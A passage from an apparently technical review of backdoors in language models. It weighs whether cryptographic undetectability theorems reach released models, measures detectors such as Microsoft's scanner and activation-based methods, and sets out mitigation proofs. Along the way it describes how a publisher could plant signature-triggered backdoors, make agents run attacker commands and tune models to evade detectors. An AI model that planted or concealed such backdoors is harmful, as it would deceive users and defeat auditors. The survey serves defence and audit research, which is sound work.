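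The method depends on memorised examples and mainly covers fixed triggers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoor that fires when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, and found only weak signs of memorisation. Their own method trains a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out by about six standard deviations, so an auditor would know where to look for real triggers. But they don't expect the method to find an arbitrary string, such as a random passphrase, because no related prompts would reveal it.

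### What the publisher controls besides the labels

Kaneko's definition fits an outsider who can only add training examples, such as someone who plants documents on websites that a publisher will later copy. A publisher controls the whole process and has other ways to install a rule:

| How the rule gets in | Example | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | Most poisoning attacks on language models | Yes |
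| Secret in the prompt | A key in the operator's instructions | Yes, because the auditor can read it |
| Choice of training inputs | Inputs designed to reveal a key | No |
| Random numbers used in training | The Fourier and colliding-input backdoors | No |
| Weights or code edited directly | The signature check, or a cryptographic circuit written into a transformer | No |
| Outside server | A remote signature check | No |

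Kaneko reports that every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of the routes that the theorem does not rule out. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can recognise a trigger while the model is in use. It lets the planter choose the model's function directly, which poisoning does not allow.

Under the hard rule from the first experiment, 160 chosen examples reveal the whole key, whereas 10,000 random triggers had taught the models nothing. If a training input has 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, its label gives the leading binary digit of w₁. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 gives the other nine digits, and the same ten inputs can be made for each of the 16 positions. An auditor who collected ordinary triggers would not have these inputs. Whether fine-tuning on them could produce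 a working backdoor is a separate question, but *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves a similar result for the odd-or-even problem. A small network that sees inputs with few 1s first can learn rules that networks of any size fail to learn in the same number of steps from the same examples in random order.

Training text can also include the working that leads to an answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write their working one bit at a time, each bit depending on a weighted sum of recent ones. A learner can find the weights efficiently from the working but, under an assumption that follows from the security of RSA, not from the final answers alone. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*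 (2026) finds a similar gap when examples arrive one at a time.

Language models learn from whole responses, so a publisher could train one on examples that write out the steps of a keyed check. Kaneko's theorem extends to any data that can be computed efficiently from labelled inputs, but it does not cover steps that depend on a key that is hard to recover, because those cannot be computed this way. After training, the models that Joshi and colleagues study still write out every step before they answer. If a backdoored model did the same, anyone who captured its output on a few triggers would have the same kind of data that the publisher trained it on. To avoid this, the publisher would have to get the model to do the check without writing out the steps.

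## Whether the results reach released language models

No published theorem proves that a publisher can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights of an ordinary language model. Each theorem about reading weights depends on several premises, at least one of which fails for any model that its publisher trained from start to finish and released in the usual way. Some of these failures help the auditor, while others only leave the question open.

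| Premise | Backdoors that need it | Does it hold for a released language model? |
|---|---|---|
| The planter controls training | All | Yes |
| The honest models form a known collection | All that hide from a reader of the weights | No |
| The first layer stays random | Fourier, ReLU, colliding inputs | No |
| Honest publishers obfuscate their models | Obfuscated check | No |
| The hidden behaviour is a changed label or a collision | Fourier, ReLU, colliding inputs, image classifiers | Seldom |
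| The underlying problem is hard at real layer widths | Fourier, ReLU, colliding inputs, image classifiers | Probably for lattices, not for planted clique |
| The stored weights are precise enough | Fourier, colliding inputs | Not at 8 bits per weight |

### Control of training and the missing reference

In the 2022 white-box constructions, the planter changes only the random numbers used to generate the first layer. The publisher of a language model chooses the training text, its order, the starting weights and all the later tuning, and can also edit the finished weights. The publisher loses this control at release. Users then compress the model or train it further, and a backdoor has to survive whatever changes they make.

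Nobody outside the company can tell what honest training would have produced. This prevents cryptographers from stating a theorem, but it doesn't make it any harder for the publisher to hide a backdoor. The theorems require that no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, while the publisher of a language model only has to avoid what an auditor would call strange, and auditors have few models of the same size to compare it with.

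Publishers of open weights don't obfuscate them, so an obfuscated release would be conspicuous. Researchers have also written cryptographic checks directly into the weights of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Eggen and colleagues say these checks can't be triggered efficiently without the key but aren't fully hidden from someone who inspects the weights. Kaneko cites them as a case where a key enters the weights by a route other than labels.

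### The first layer of a language model

The colliding-input backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't fit a language model's first layer, although the layer has a suitable shape. The backdoor needs many more columns than rows. The first layer is a table with one column of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary, and in Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, it has 4,096 rows and about 128,000 columns. There are three reasons the construction doesn't fit.

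The first is that training changes the table, giving related words similar columns. A publisher could freeze a random table instead, but an auditor would quickly notice that the columns for "dog" and "puppy" were not similar.

Second, the key is a list of +1s and −1s that the attacker adds to the input numbers. Each position in a prompt selects exactly one column, so its list of input numbers is a single 1 among 128,000 zeros. Adding the key to that list gives numbers that no prompt can produce, so the attacker cannot apply the key by typing a prompt.

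The proof also requires the later layers to keep different inputs measurably apart. Most current language models rescale their internal state to a standard length just before the output. Two states that point in the same direction but differ in length then produce the same output, so an outsider might find collisions in the later layers without attacking the first layer.

### Text and actions in place of labels

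The backdoors in the white-box theorems about random layers have simple effects. The Fourier key reverses a yes-or-no answer, the ReLU key turns a no into a yes, and the colliding-input key makes two inputs look alike to the model. Users of language models worry about other behaviours, such as a coding agent running an attacker's code on their machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned training data and poisoned model files can lead to this. To run a command, the agent must output the right tokens in the right order, and reversing a total or raising an average doesn't make it do that.

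The black-box theorem is more flexible because its proof doesn't depend on the content of the planted answer. If a publisher adds a check for a valid signature at the end of the prompt, and has a malicious model answer when the signature passes, the same reduction applies. The planted answer can be a paragraph, a program or a command. A 512-bit signature is 128 hexadecimal characters, which would fit easily into a web page or code file that an agent reads.

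This result therefore applies to language models, but only when auditors are limited to sending prompts, such as when they test a model on its owner's servers.

Open-ended behaviour also makes it hard to say what counts as a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored language models to test detectors, point out that any capable model will switch to Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". This resembles a trigger, but nobody objects to it. They argue that a defender must therefore know the attacker's objective in advance. The bank with the loan classifier knows it, because the only useful thing Snoogle could sell is a loan approval. Someone auditing a general-purpose agent would have to list every harmful thing it could do.

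### Real layer widths

The difficulty of a lattice problem depends mainly on its dimension. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the current US standard for lattice-based encryption, relies on a problem in 512 dimensions. Most layers of Llama-3-8B output 4,096 numbers. If someone built the Fourier backdoor into a frozen layer this wide and spread the key over every coordinate, the known lattice algorithms would probably fail to find it.

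The ReLU backdoor and the one that Choudhary and colleagues planted in image classifiers rely on sparse PCA being hard, and the evidence for that is much weaker at this width. It comes from planted clique, the puzzle about a hidden group of friends, which is easy among 4,096 people. Suppose the planted group has 20 members, while chance alone would produce groups of at most about 18. A computer can find the 20 as follows.

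1. Pick five people at random who are all friends with one another.
2. List everyone who is friends with all five. About 128 people will be on the list by chance.
3. Search this short list for an unusually large group of mutual friends.

If the first five all belong to the planted group, its other 15 members are on the list and the third step finds them almost immediately. The first five all belong to the group about once in 600 million tries, so a single large server should need no more than a few days. Larger planted groups are easier to find.

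The search doesn't contradict the conjecture, because the work it takes grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the population. It also doesn't reveal a spike in a network's weights, since the reduction proves only that finding the spike is at least as hard as finding the group. But when the group is this easy to find, the reduction gives no reason to think the spike is hard to find.

### Rounding the weights

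The Fourier backdoor depends on precise weights. With 4,096 coordinates, its key has length 2√4,096 = 128. Rounding a row of weights changes the product of that row and the key by about 128 times the typical rounding error. The backdoor works by shifting each feature half a turn, so an error of a large fraction of a turn spoils it. These are estimates for standard normal weights:

| Storage format | Rounding error per weight | Error in the shift, in turns | Average reversal that remains |
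|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, half precision | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 99% |
| 16 bits, bfloat16 | 0.0017 | 0.2 | 41% |
| 8 bits | 0.008 | 1 | None |

Bfloat16, a common format for language models, can store very large and very small numbers but keeps few digits of each. With enough features, the backdoor might still change many answers in this format, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that it works. Users often quantize open models, rounding the weights to 8 or even 4 bits to save memory. The proof of undetectability still holds after rounding, but at 8 bits the backdoor no longer has any effect.

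Backdoors that a language model learns from poisoned examples don't need such exact cancellation. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned some of their backdoored models on top of weights quantized to 4 or 8 bits, and these models still learned their triggers. Users therefore can't count on quantization to remove this kind of backdoor.

### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results found by an internal version of its Claude model. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern allows shorter keys. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each repeating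 block and the number of blocks is fixed. That is more than any polynomial but far less than cryptographers had believed necessary.

The reductions for the Fourier and colliding-input backdoors start from worst-case problems on arbitrary lattices, so the backdoor proofs don't rely on structured ones. Anthropic reported no better attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice-based systems. CIRG regards the findings as meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. Even for the smallest structured standards, it estimates that the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, though it expects the attack to improve.

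Two other developments from 2026 don't appear to threaten the proofs. In the summer Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would have undermined both lattice-based backdoors. By 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that no repair to its analysis could make the algorithm work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time in the worst case. CIRG notes that this has led to slightly faster classical attacks, but again on structured lattices. The refutation doesn't weaken planted clique, a separate conjecture about random graphs that nobody derived from the hypothesis.

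Signature checks are more vulnerable. Anthropic's July attack on the HAWK signature scheme came with code that should recover a secret key for the scheme's smallest version in under four hours on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). No production system used HAWK. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms but said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected.

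Ngo and colleagues used Ed25519, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, for one of their signature backdoors. One cryptographer inferred from a US National Security Agency list that such curves are probably weaker than people thought. If so, outsiders may one day be able to forge triggers for that backdoor. The security firm Bitsight, however, reads the list as an inventory checklist that doesn't imply any of these curves is broken.

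Obfuscation has the least settled foundations of the three. Its best-supported constructions use special elliptic curves that allow an operation called a pairing. An attack on elliptic curves in general might also apply to them, but neither company has suggested that its findings do. This question has no practical effect on released models, because nobody can obfuscate a useful language model.

Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic primitive and were not expected to. That expectation looks less reliable after the December announcement. The lattice assumptions behind the backdoor proofs have not been broken so far, but AI systems are now very good at searching for attacks on them.

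### Microsoft's scanner

Auditors also have detectors backed by measured error rates rather than proofs. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built the scanner that makes poisoned models output their training examples. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger.

1. Prompt the model to recite, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and pick out the strings that recur, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
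3. Put short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions, and score each piece by how strongly it acts like a trigger.
4. Keep the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The third step checks for three signs. In a language model, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token draws on earlier ones, and in backdoored models the tokens of the question draw very little on the trigger. The trigger also makes the output much more predictable and the model's normal answer unlikely.

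The fourth step is less general than the others. It flags a model if the answers to different questions become much more alike, or if the share of insecure code at least doubles. A backdoor that slanted political advice, for example, might change the answers without meeting either condition. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that an auditor could add further tests, but the auditor would first have to think of the behaviour to test for.

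The 47 backdoored test models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 45 of them themselves. The scanner missed six of the 47. Among models with a fixed planted response, it caught all 12 built on Phi-4-mini but only four of six built on a small Qwen model. It missed backdoors mainly because its second step failed to isolate the trigger or its third step ranked the trigger too low. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 20 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

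Microsoft (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. It works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that someone planting a backdoor could train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the clues they rely on.

When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the recitation step on their Harry Potter backdoor, only one of 512 outputs was related to it. That output was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

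### Other detectors

Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, examined a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command, planted by editing finished weights. Without a reference model, detectors written by AI agents flagged 91.4 percent of the edited models and 9.7 percent of clean ones. If an auditor initially puts the probability of this particular kind of edit at 1 percent, a pass lowers it to about 0.1 percent. A flag raises it only to about 9 percent, because among 10,000 models the detector would flag about 91 edited ones and 960 clean ones.

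Hughes and colleagues could easily tell that something was odd about their backdoored models, but recovering the triggers was hard. Two methods that search for prompts producing the unwanted behaviour found general-purpose jailbreaks instead of any triggers. The best method, which measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusals, recovered 42 percent of the triggers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which presents the same benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoors.

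The models were odd partly because the backdoors were planted crudely. Compared with clean fine-tuning, the poisoning changed accuracy on a truthfulness test by −7.5 to +10 points, and in many models plenty of ordinary tokens also worked as triggers. A careful publisher would try to avoid both side effects.

Another group of methods looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that indicates hidden behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use such directions to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal numbers while it runs. One vector, built from six general questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work to detect backdoored models, did no better than a random vector. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a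 whole family of models without breaking them.

A vector built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger wouldn't need to search for it. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon found Anthropic's method similarly disappointing because it gave harmless but unusual strings about the same scores as real triggers.

Knowing the trigger makes a backdoor far easier to detect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion weights that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, to distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so an auditor who finds such a feature may not have found the cause of the behaviour.

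Knowing the planted behaviour also helps, but less. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from that behaviour and searched for what triggered it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Known backdoors and unknown ones

A detector's measured success rate is an average over the backdoors its testers collected. A dishonest publisher can instead design a backdoor to evade the detector, by reading its description, running its code on the model before release and adjusting the model until it passes. DFBScanner, the weight-based detector for image classifiers, missed most backdoors once the attacker knew how it worked. Hughes and colleagues included backdoored models in their benchmark that were trained to resemble clean models internally, because they expected attackers to do the same.

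Released models may also differ from the test models in training and size. Researchers usually fine-tune a finished open model on a modest set of poisoned examples, which the model may then memorise. A publisher could instead mix the examples into the original training, repeat each one less often, or continue with ordinary training afterwards. GLM-5.3 has more than 50 times as many weights as the largest model in the Microsoft tests.

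Detectors can perform poorly even when nobody is trying to evade them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models, and both did worse than in their original papers. ICLScan detected a third of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models.

None of this proves that a well-hidden backdoor in a language model is undetectable, but the lack of a proof doesn't make audits reliable. AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, is an example of a system that is strong without such a proof. Nobody has derived its security from a well-studied mathematical problem, as cryptographers have for lattice schemes, yet it has resisted attack for more than 25 years. According to The Hacker News, the improved attack on AES-128 that Anthropic found in July covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needs an impractical amount of data.

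Confidence in backdoor detectors might grow the way confidence in AES did. People trust AES because skilled attackers who know its full design have spent decades trying to break it and published their failures. The equivalent for backdoors would be repeated contests in which one team, with full knowledge of the detectors, plants backdoors in large models and another team searches for them. The published tests fall far short of this, so a clean result from today's detectors is good evidence against carelessly made or well-known backdoors but weak evidence against carefully hidden ones.

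### Auditing a modified copy

An auditor who holds a trusted original can subtract its weights from those of an altered copy, and altered copies are common. According to Harabor and colleagues, more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered an open model to stop it from refusing requests. Individuals upload most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times.

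The usual form of abliteration removes one direction from the model's internal activity, so each altered table of weights should differ from the original in a simple, predictable way. The uploader has to explain any other change.

Fine-tuned models are harder to audit because ordinary training changes most of the weights a little. *Watch the Weights* (2025) nevertheless proposes a way to identify what fine-tuning added by comparing the base and fine-tuned weights, without the fine-tuning data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours, including planted backdoors. zxsimon also made more progress by comparing suspect models with their base than by looking for general signs of deception.

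In theory, an uploader could still hide a change under random noise, as in the theorem of Choudhary and colleagues. But an uploader who claims only to have removed refusals has no reason to add noise to the weights.

When no trusted original exists, the imitation model that Haselhorst and colleagues train can stand in for one. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate*, a summary of their work, argues that the imitation will miss the hidden behaviour because that behaviour doesn't follow naturally from the harmless examples. The substitute helps only if the model trained to imitate had no backdoor of its own.

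Comparing a model with its real original can also miss a backdoor. For example, comparing an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 with Z.ai's own release would reveal nothing about a backdoor that Z.ai had trained in, because both models would contain it and the subtraction would cancel it out.

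## Removing or blocking a backdoor without detecting it

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to get rid of one. Computer scientist Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. Making a model safe to use without first deciding whether it has a backdoor is called mitigation. The user can either change the weights or leave them alone and process the model's inputs and answers. Most methods with proofs take the second approach, and they require the task to have a structure that most language-model work lacks.

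### Further training

The simplest method is to continue training the model on clean data, which many users of open models already do to adapt them. A little extra training might disrupt the backdoor, and it takes far less computation than training a new model.

Gradient descent estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on the training examples, then adjusts the weight to reduce that error. If none of the examples contains a trigger, a weight that matters only for triggers has no effect on the error, so training doesn't change it. For example, the last unit of the signature check outputs zero on any input without a valid signature, and it still outputs zero after a tiny change to any weight inside the check. Users can't forge signatures, so their examples never change those weights, while the rest of the model trains normally.

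In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general result. Anyone can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers as before but gradient descent never changes it, a property they call persistence. The recipe has two steps:

1. Put three copies of the network side by side and give them all the same input.
2. Add a final unit that takes a majority vote.

If the copies' answers v₁, v₂ and v₃ are each 0 or 1, the final unit fires when v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The copies always agree, so the total is always 0 or 3, and any threshold between those numbers gives the same result. No small change to a single weight affects an answer, so the gradient is zero for every input and every measure of error. The new network is about three times the size of the old one and has one extra layer.

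This result has limited bearing on ordinary fine-tuning. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1. Gradient descent can't train a network made of such units, so language models use smoother ones. The proof also covers only changes to one weight at a time. Rounding the weights or adding noise to them changes all three copies and could change two votes at once. An auditor inspecting the weights would see three identical copies and could delete two of them. Even a user who never inspected them would notice that the model learned nothing from fine-tuning. A planter would do better to protect only the backdoor, as the signature check does.

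Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the gradient. This would hardly damage a protected check, because with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a typical decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink the weights by about 0.1 percent.

Backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples are less protected, because the weights that respond to the trigger usually also affect the model's other behavior. Fine-tuning may therefore disturb the backdoor, but only by accident, so its effect is uneven. Researchers who planted the backdoor can measure the effect by trying the trigger, but a user who fine-tunes a suspect language model doesn't know the trigger and so can't tell whether this removed the backdoor.

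### Averaging over nearby inputs

Randomized smoothing leaves the weights alone. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this for models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. If h is the suspect model, h̃ is its smoothed version and σ is the width of the noise, then for any two inputs x and y

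|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − y‖.

This holds however the planter designed h, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs cover almost the same points. Smoothing also blurs real distinctions, which reduces accuracy. If the inputs are spread evenly over some region and the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of values in each input.

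The guarantee is weak against a trigger that changes many input values. A 512-bit signature and its answer bit can change 513 bits, a distance of about 23 if each bit is 0 or 1. By the formula, keeping the effect on the output below 0.25 would take noise with a width of about 350, which would completely obscure the input. Under the general bound on the number of runs, the user also needs about 1,500 runs of the model for each answer to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99.9 percent confidence, and about 150,000 to estimate it to within 0.01.

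Far less noise would defeat the basic signature backdoor in practice, because a single wrong bit makes a signature invalid. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code, which recovers a message from a damaged copy, would let the check tolerate noise that is small compared with the change the trigger makes. The user therefore has to guess how far the planter will move inputs, and a planter who knows the user's noise level can move them further.

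In their 2024 paper on oblivious defence, Goldwasser and colleagues identify a more basic weakness. Smoothing ensures that similar inputs get similar answers, but those answers can all be wrong. Suppose a tax authority hires a company to train a model that screens filings for fraud, and the company wants the model to clear everyone on a secret whitelist. For each person on the list, the company can corrupt the model's answers on every filing that resembles theirs. Smoothing then averages over corrupted answers and returns the company's choice. Ordinary testing won't reveal this, because the corrupted regions together contain a negligible share of all possible filings.

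Smoothing is hard to apply to text because there is no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise, and outputs such as essays can't be averaged. The closest substitute might be paraphrasing each prompt before the model sees it. That would destroy a signature or a random passphrase, but it would also damage prompts where exact wording matters, such as code. It would do little against a trigger that depends on subject matter, like the Harry Potter backdoor described earlier, because every paraphrase of such a prompt is also a trigger.

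### Correcting a program with its own answers

To find the answer for a suspicious input, Goldwasser and colleagues query the model on random inputs rather than on that input or ones near it. They then compute the answer from the model's outputs. Computer scientists developed this technique in the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

Take a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n and gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. The corrected program C picks a random number u and computes

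C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

Say n is 100, the sum is 38 + 47, and u is 71. C first uses P to compute 38 + 71, which is 9, and 47 − 71, which is 76. It then uses P to add 9 and 76, which gives the right answer, 85, without ever running P on 38 + 47. All three results are right about 61 percent of the time, since 0.85³ is 0.61. C therefore repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common result. For large n, a majority of 301 repetitions is wrong about once in 40,000 times.

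The example works because the errors fall at random. A planter could instead make P wrong on every sum that begins with 38. That is only 1 percent of sums when n is 100, but C's first query would always fail. To defend against a planter, each query, taken by itself, must look like a random draw from all the ordinary inputs, because the planter can't corrupt many of those without making the model visibly inaccurate.

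### A result the planter can't influence

In Goldwasser and colleagues' security definition, the defender chooses a collection of clean models that doesn't depend on the suspect one, such as the models an honest training run would produce. A mitigator is secure if its output is almost the same as a random draw from this collection, whatever suspect model the planter supplied. A global mitigator produces a whole new model, while a local one produces only the answer to a particular input, which can take much less computation.

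The guarantee has two conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with labelled examples. The true rule that connects inputs to labels must also belong to a suitable family, which is an assumption about the task. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the planter. Mitigation must also take fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the user could throw the suspect one away and train a replacement.

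### Rules made of a few large parities

The global result concerns inputs made of n values, each +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the values. For example, the majority vote of three values is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if all its nonzero weights are at least τ in size. The majority vote has τ = ½. If the true rule is close to such a function, the mitigator does the following.

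1. Query the suspect model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds a function's large parities.
2. Ignore the model's weights for those parities, and estimate new ones from the user's own labelled examples.
3. Output the new weighted sum.

The planter can't affect the result. Two functions that agree on nearly all inputs must give each parity nearly the same weight, so the same parities matter in every model that is accurate enough. The first step therefore finds the same list of parities for every such model, and the second step doesn't use the model.

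The theorem requires the suspect model to be very accurate. For yes-or-no labels, it allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is 1 in 576 for the majority vote. If the label instead depends on ten unknown values out of 1,024, τ could be as low as 1/512, and the model could make no more than about one mistake in 38 million inputs. If the model is accurate enough, mitigation takes polynomial time. Someone learning such a rule from random examples alone would have about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten values to consider, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists for learning it this way.

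### Linear and polynomial rules

The local results concern inputs made of n real numbers, spread evenly over a convex region (one without dents or holes). The basic mitigator is for cases where the true label is close to a linear function of these numbers and the user wants the label of an input x\* that the planter may have targeted.

1. Draw a random input x from the region.
2. Draw a second input x′ on the line that runs from x\* through x, in such a way that x′ by itself is also a random draw from the region.
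3. Query the model at both points, fit a straight line to the two answers, and read off its value at x\*.
4. Repeat many times and take the median.

The planter may control every answer near x\*, but the queries seldom land there. The second step would not work if it chose x′ uniformly along the line. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre. If x\* were the centre, a uniform choice would put x′ in that region half the time, and the planter could have corrupted every answer there unnoticed.

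The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples, but it does need very precise answers. In high dimensions x and x′ usually lie far from x\* and close to each other, so a small error in either answer greatly changes the line's value at x\*. The theorem allows the error to grow by a factor of 20n, so with 1,000 input numbers, getting the label of x\* right to within 1 requires a model that is right to within 0.00005 on most inputs.

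The planter can also shift the result anywhere within the final margin of error. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second mitigator for tasks where the noise in the true labels is harmless. It compares the suspect model with some labelled examples, estimates the planter's bias and subtracts it, so the planter can make the result less precise but can't shift its average. The error then grows by about n^0.9 instead of n, which is about 500 instead of 1,000 in this example, ignoring constants.

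For a polynomial rule of degree d in n input numbers, the mitigator queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. The error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which is 16 million for a quadratic rule with 1,000 input numbers. Growth of roughly n^d is unavoidable in a closely related problem, so better algorithms may not help much.

These methods suit a user with an accurate model and few labelled examples. If a linear formula described the bank's lending decisions well, however, the bank could fit one to a few thousand old loan applications and would not need Snoogle.

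Language-model tasks don't fit the theorems' assumptions. The user would have to know the distribution of inputs, which the theorems assume is uniform over all possible inputs. For text, a uniform distribution over all strings of tokens would be almost entirely gibberish, and no publisher trains a model to be accurate on gibberish. The user would also need a way to combine the answers to random questions into the answer to a particular one. Such a method exists for arithmetic, but a calculator does arithmetic with less computation. Nobody has found one for summarising a contract or writing a program. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their theorems as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

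### Why no method works for every task

Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to explain why a mitigator that worked for any task and any distribution of inputs could not, in general, take fewer resources than training a new model.

If such a mitigator is given a model that has no backdoor and is always right, it is just a learner that can look up the label of any input. Feldman proved that these lookups don't help a learner that must work on every distribution. The user can collect enough random labelled examples to represent the task, then run the learner as if they were the only possible inputs. Whenever the learner looks up a label, the user supplies it from the stored list. Because the learner works on every distribution, it works on this one, and its result will also be accurate on the real task. The user has then trained a clean model without the suspect one,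 using about as many examples as learning takes anyway.

The argument fails if the mitigator may assume that inputs are evenly spread, because the inputs in a short stored list are not. Parities with noisy labels show how much this can matter. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn a secret parity from random examples when some labels are wrong, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds it easily by choosing its own queries.

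Mitigation fails for some tasks even when the inputs are evenly spread. If a coin toss decided each input's label, each query would reveal one label and nothing about the others. A mitigator that used k examples and q queries would learn no more than it could from about 2(k + q) random examples.

Both arguments assume that the defender can only query the model. A defender who reads the weights might do better.

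### Judging one input at a time

Christiano and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center, study a defender who has the complete model and must decide, as each input arrives, whether it activates a backdoor. The defender doesn't have to decide whether the model has one.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f from some known class.
2. Chance draws an input x\* from that distribution to be the trigger.
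3. The attacker chooses a second model f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each half the time, and must say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger x\* is random and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Suppose each model in the class outputs yes on exactly one input. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x\*, they could make f the model that outputs yes on x\* and f\* a model that outputs yes on some other random input. The defender would then see a model that outputs yes on one random input, together with an input on which it outputs no, just as when there is no backdoor.

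This differs in several ways from the mitigation setting:

| | Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the targeted input | The attacker | Chance |
| Access to the model | Queries only | Full description |
| Source of labelled examples | The real task | The suspect model |
| What the defender produces | An answer that the planter can't influence | A verdict on the input |

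If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a planted change that affects one input in a billion, the defender fails about once in a million games, up to that constant.

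The winning strategy is to relearn the model. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect model, uses the sample to predict the label of the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the model's output. The sample has to be large enough to give good predictions, but small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs where the planted model differs from the original. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

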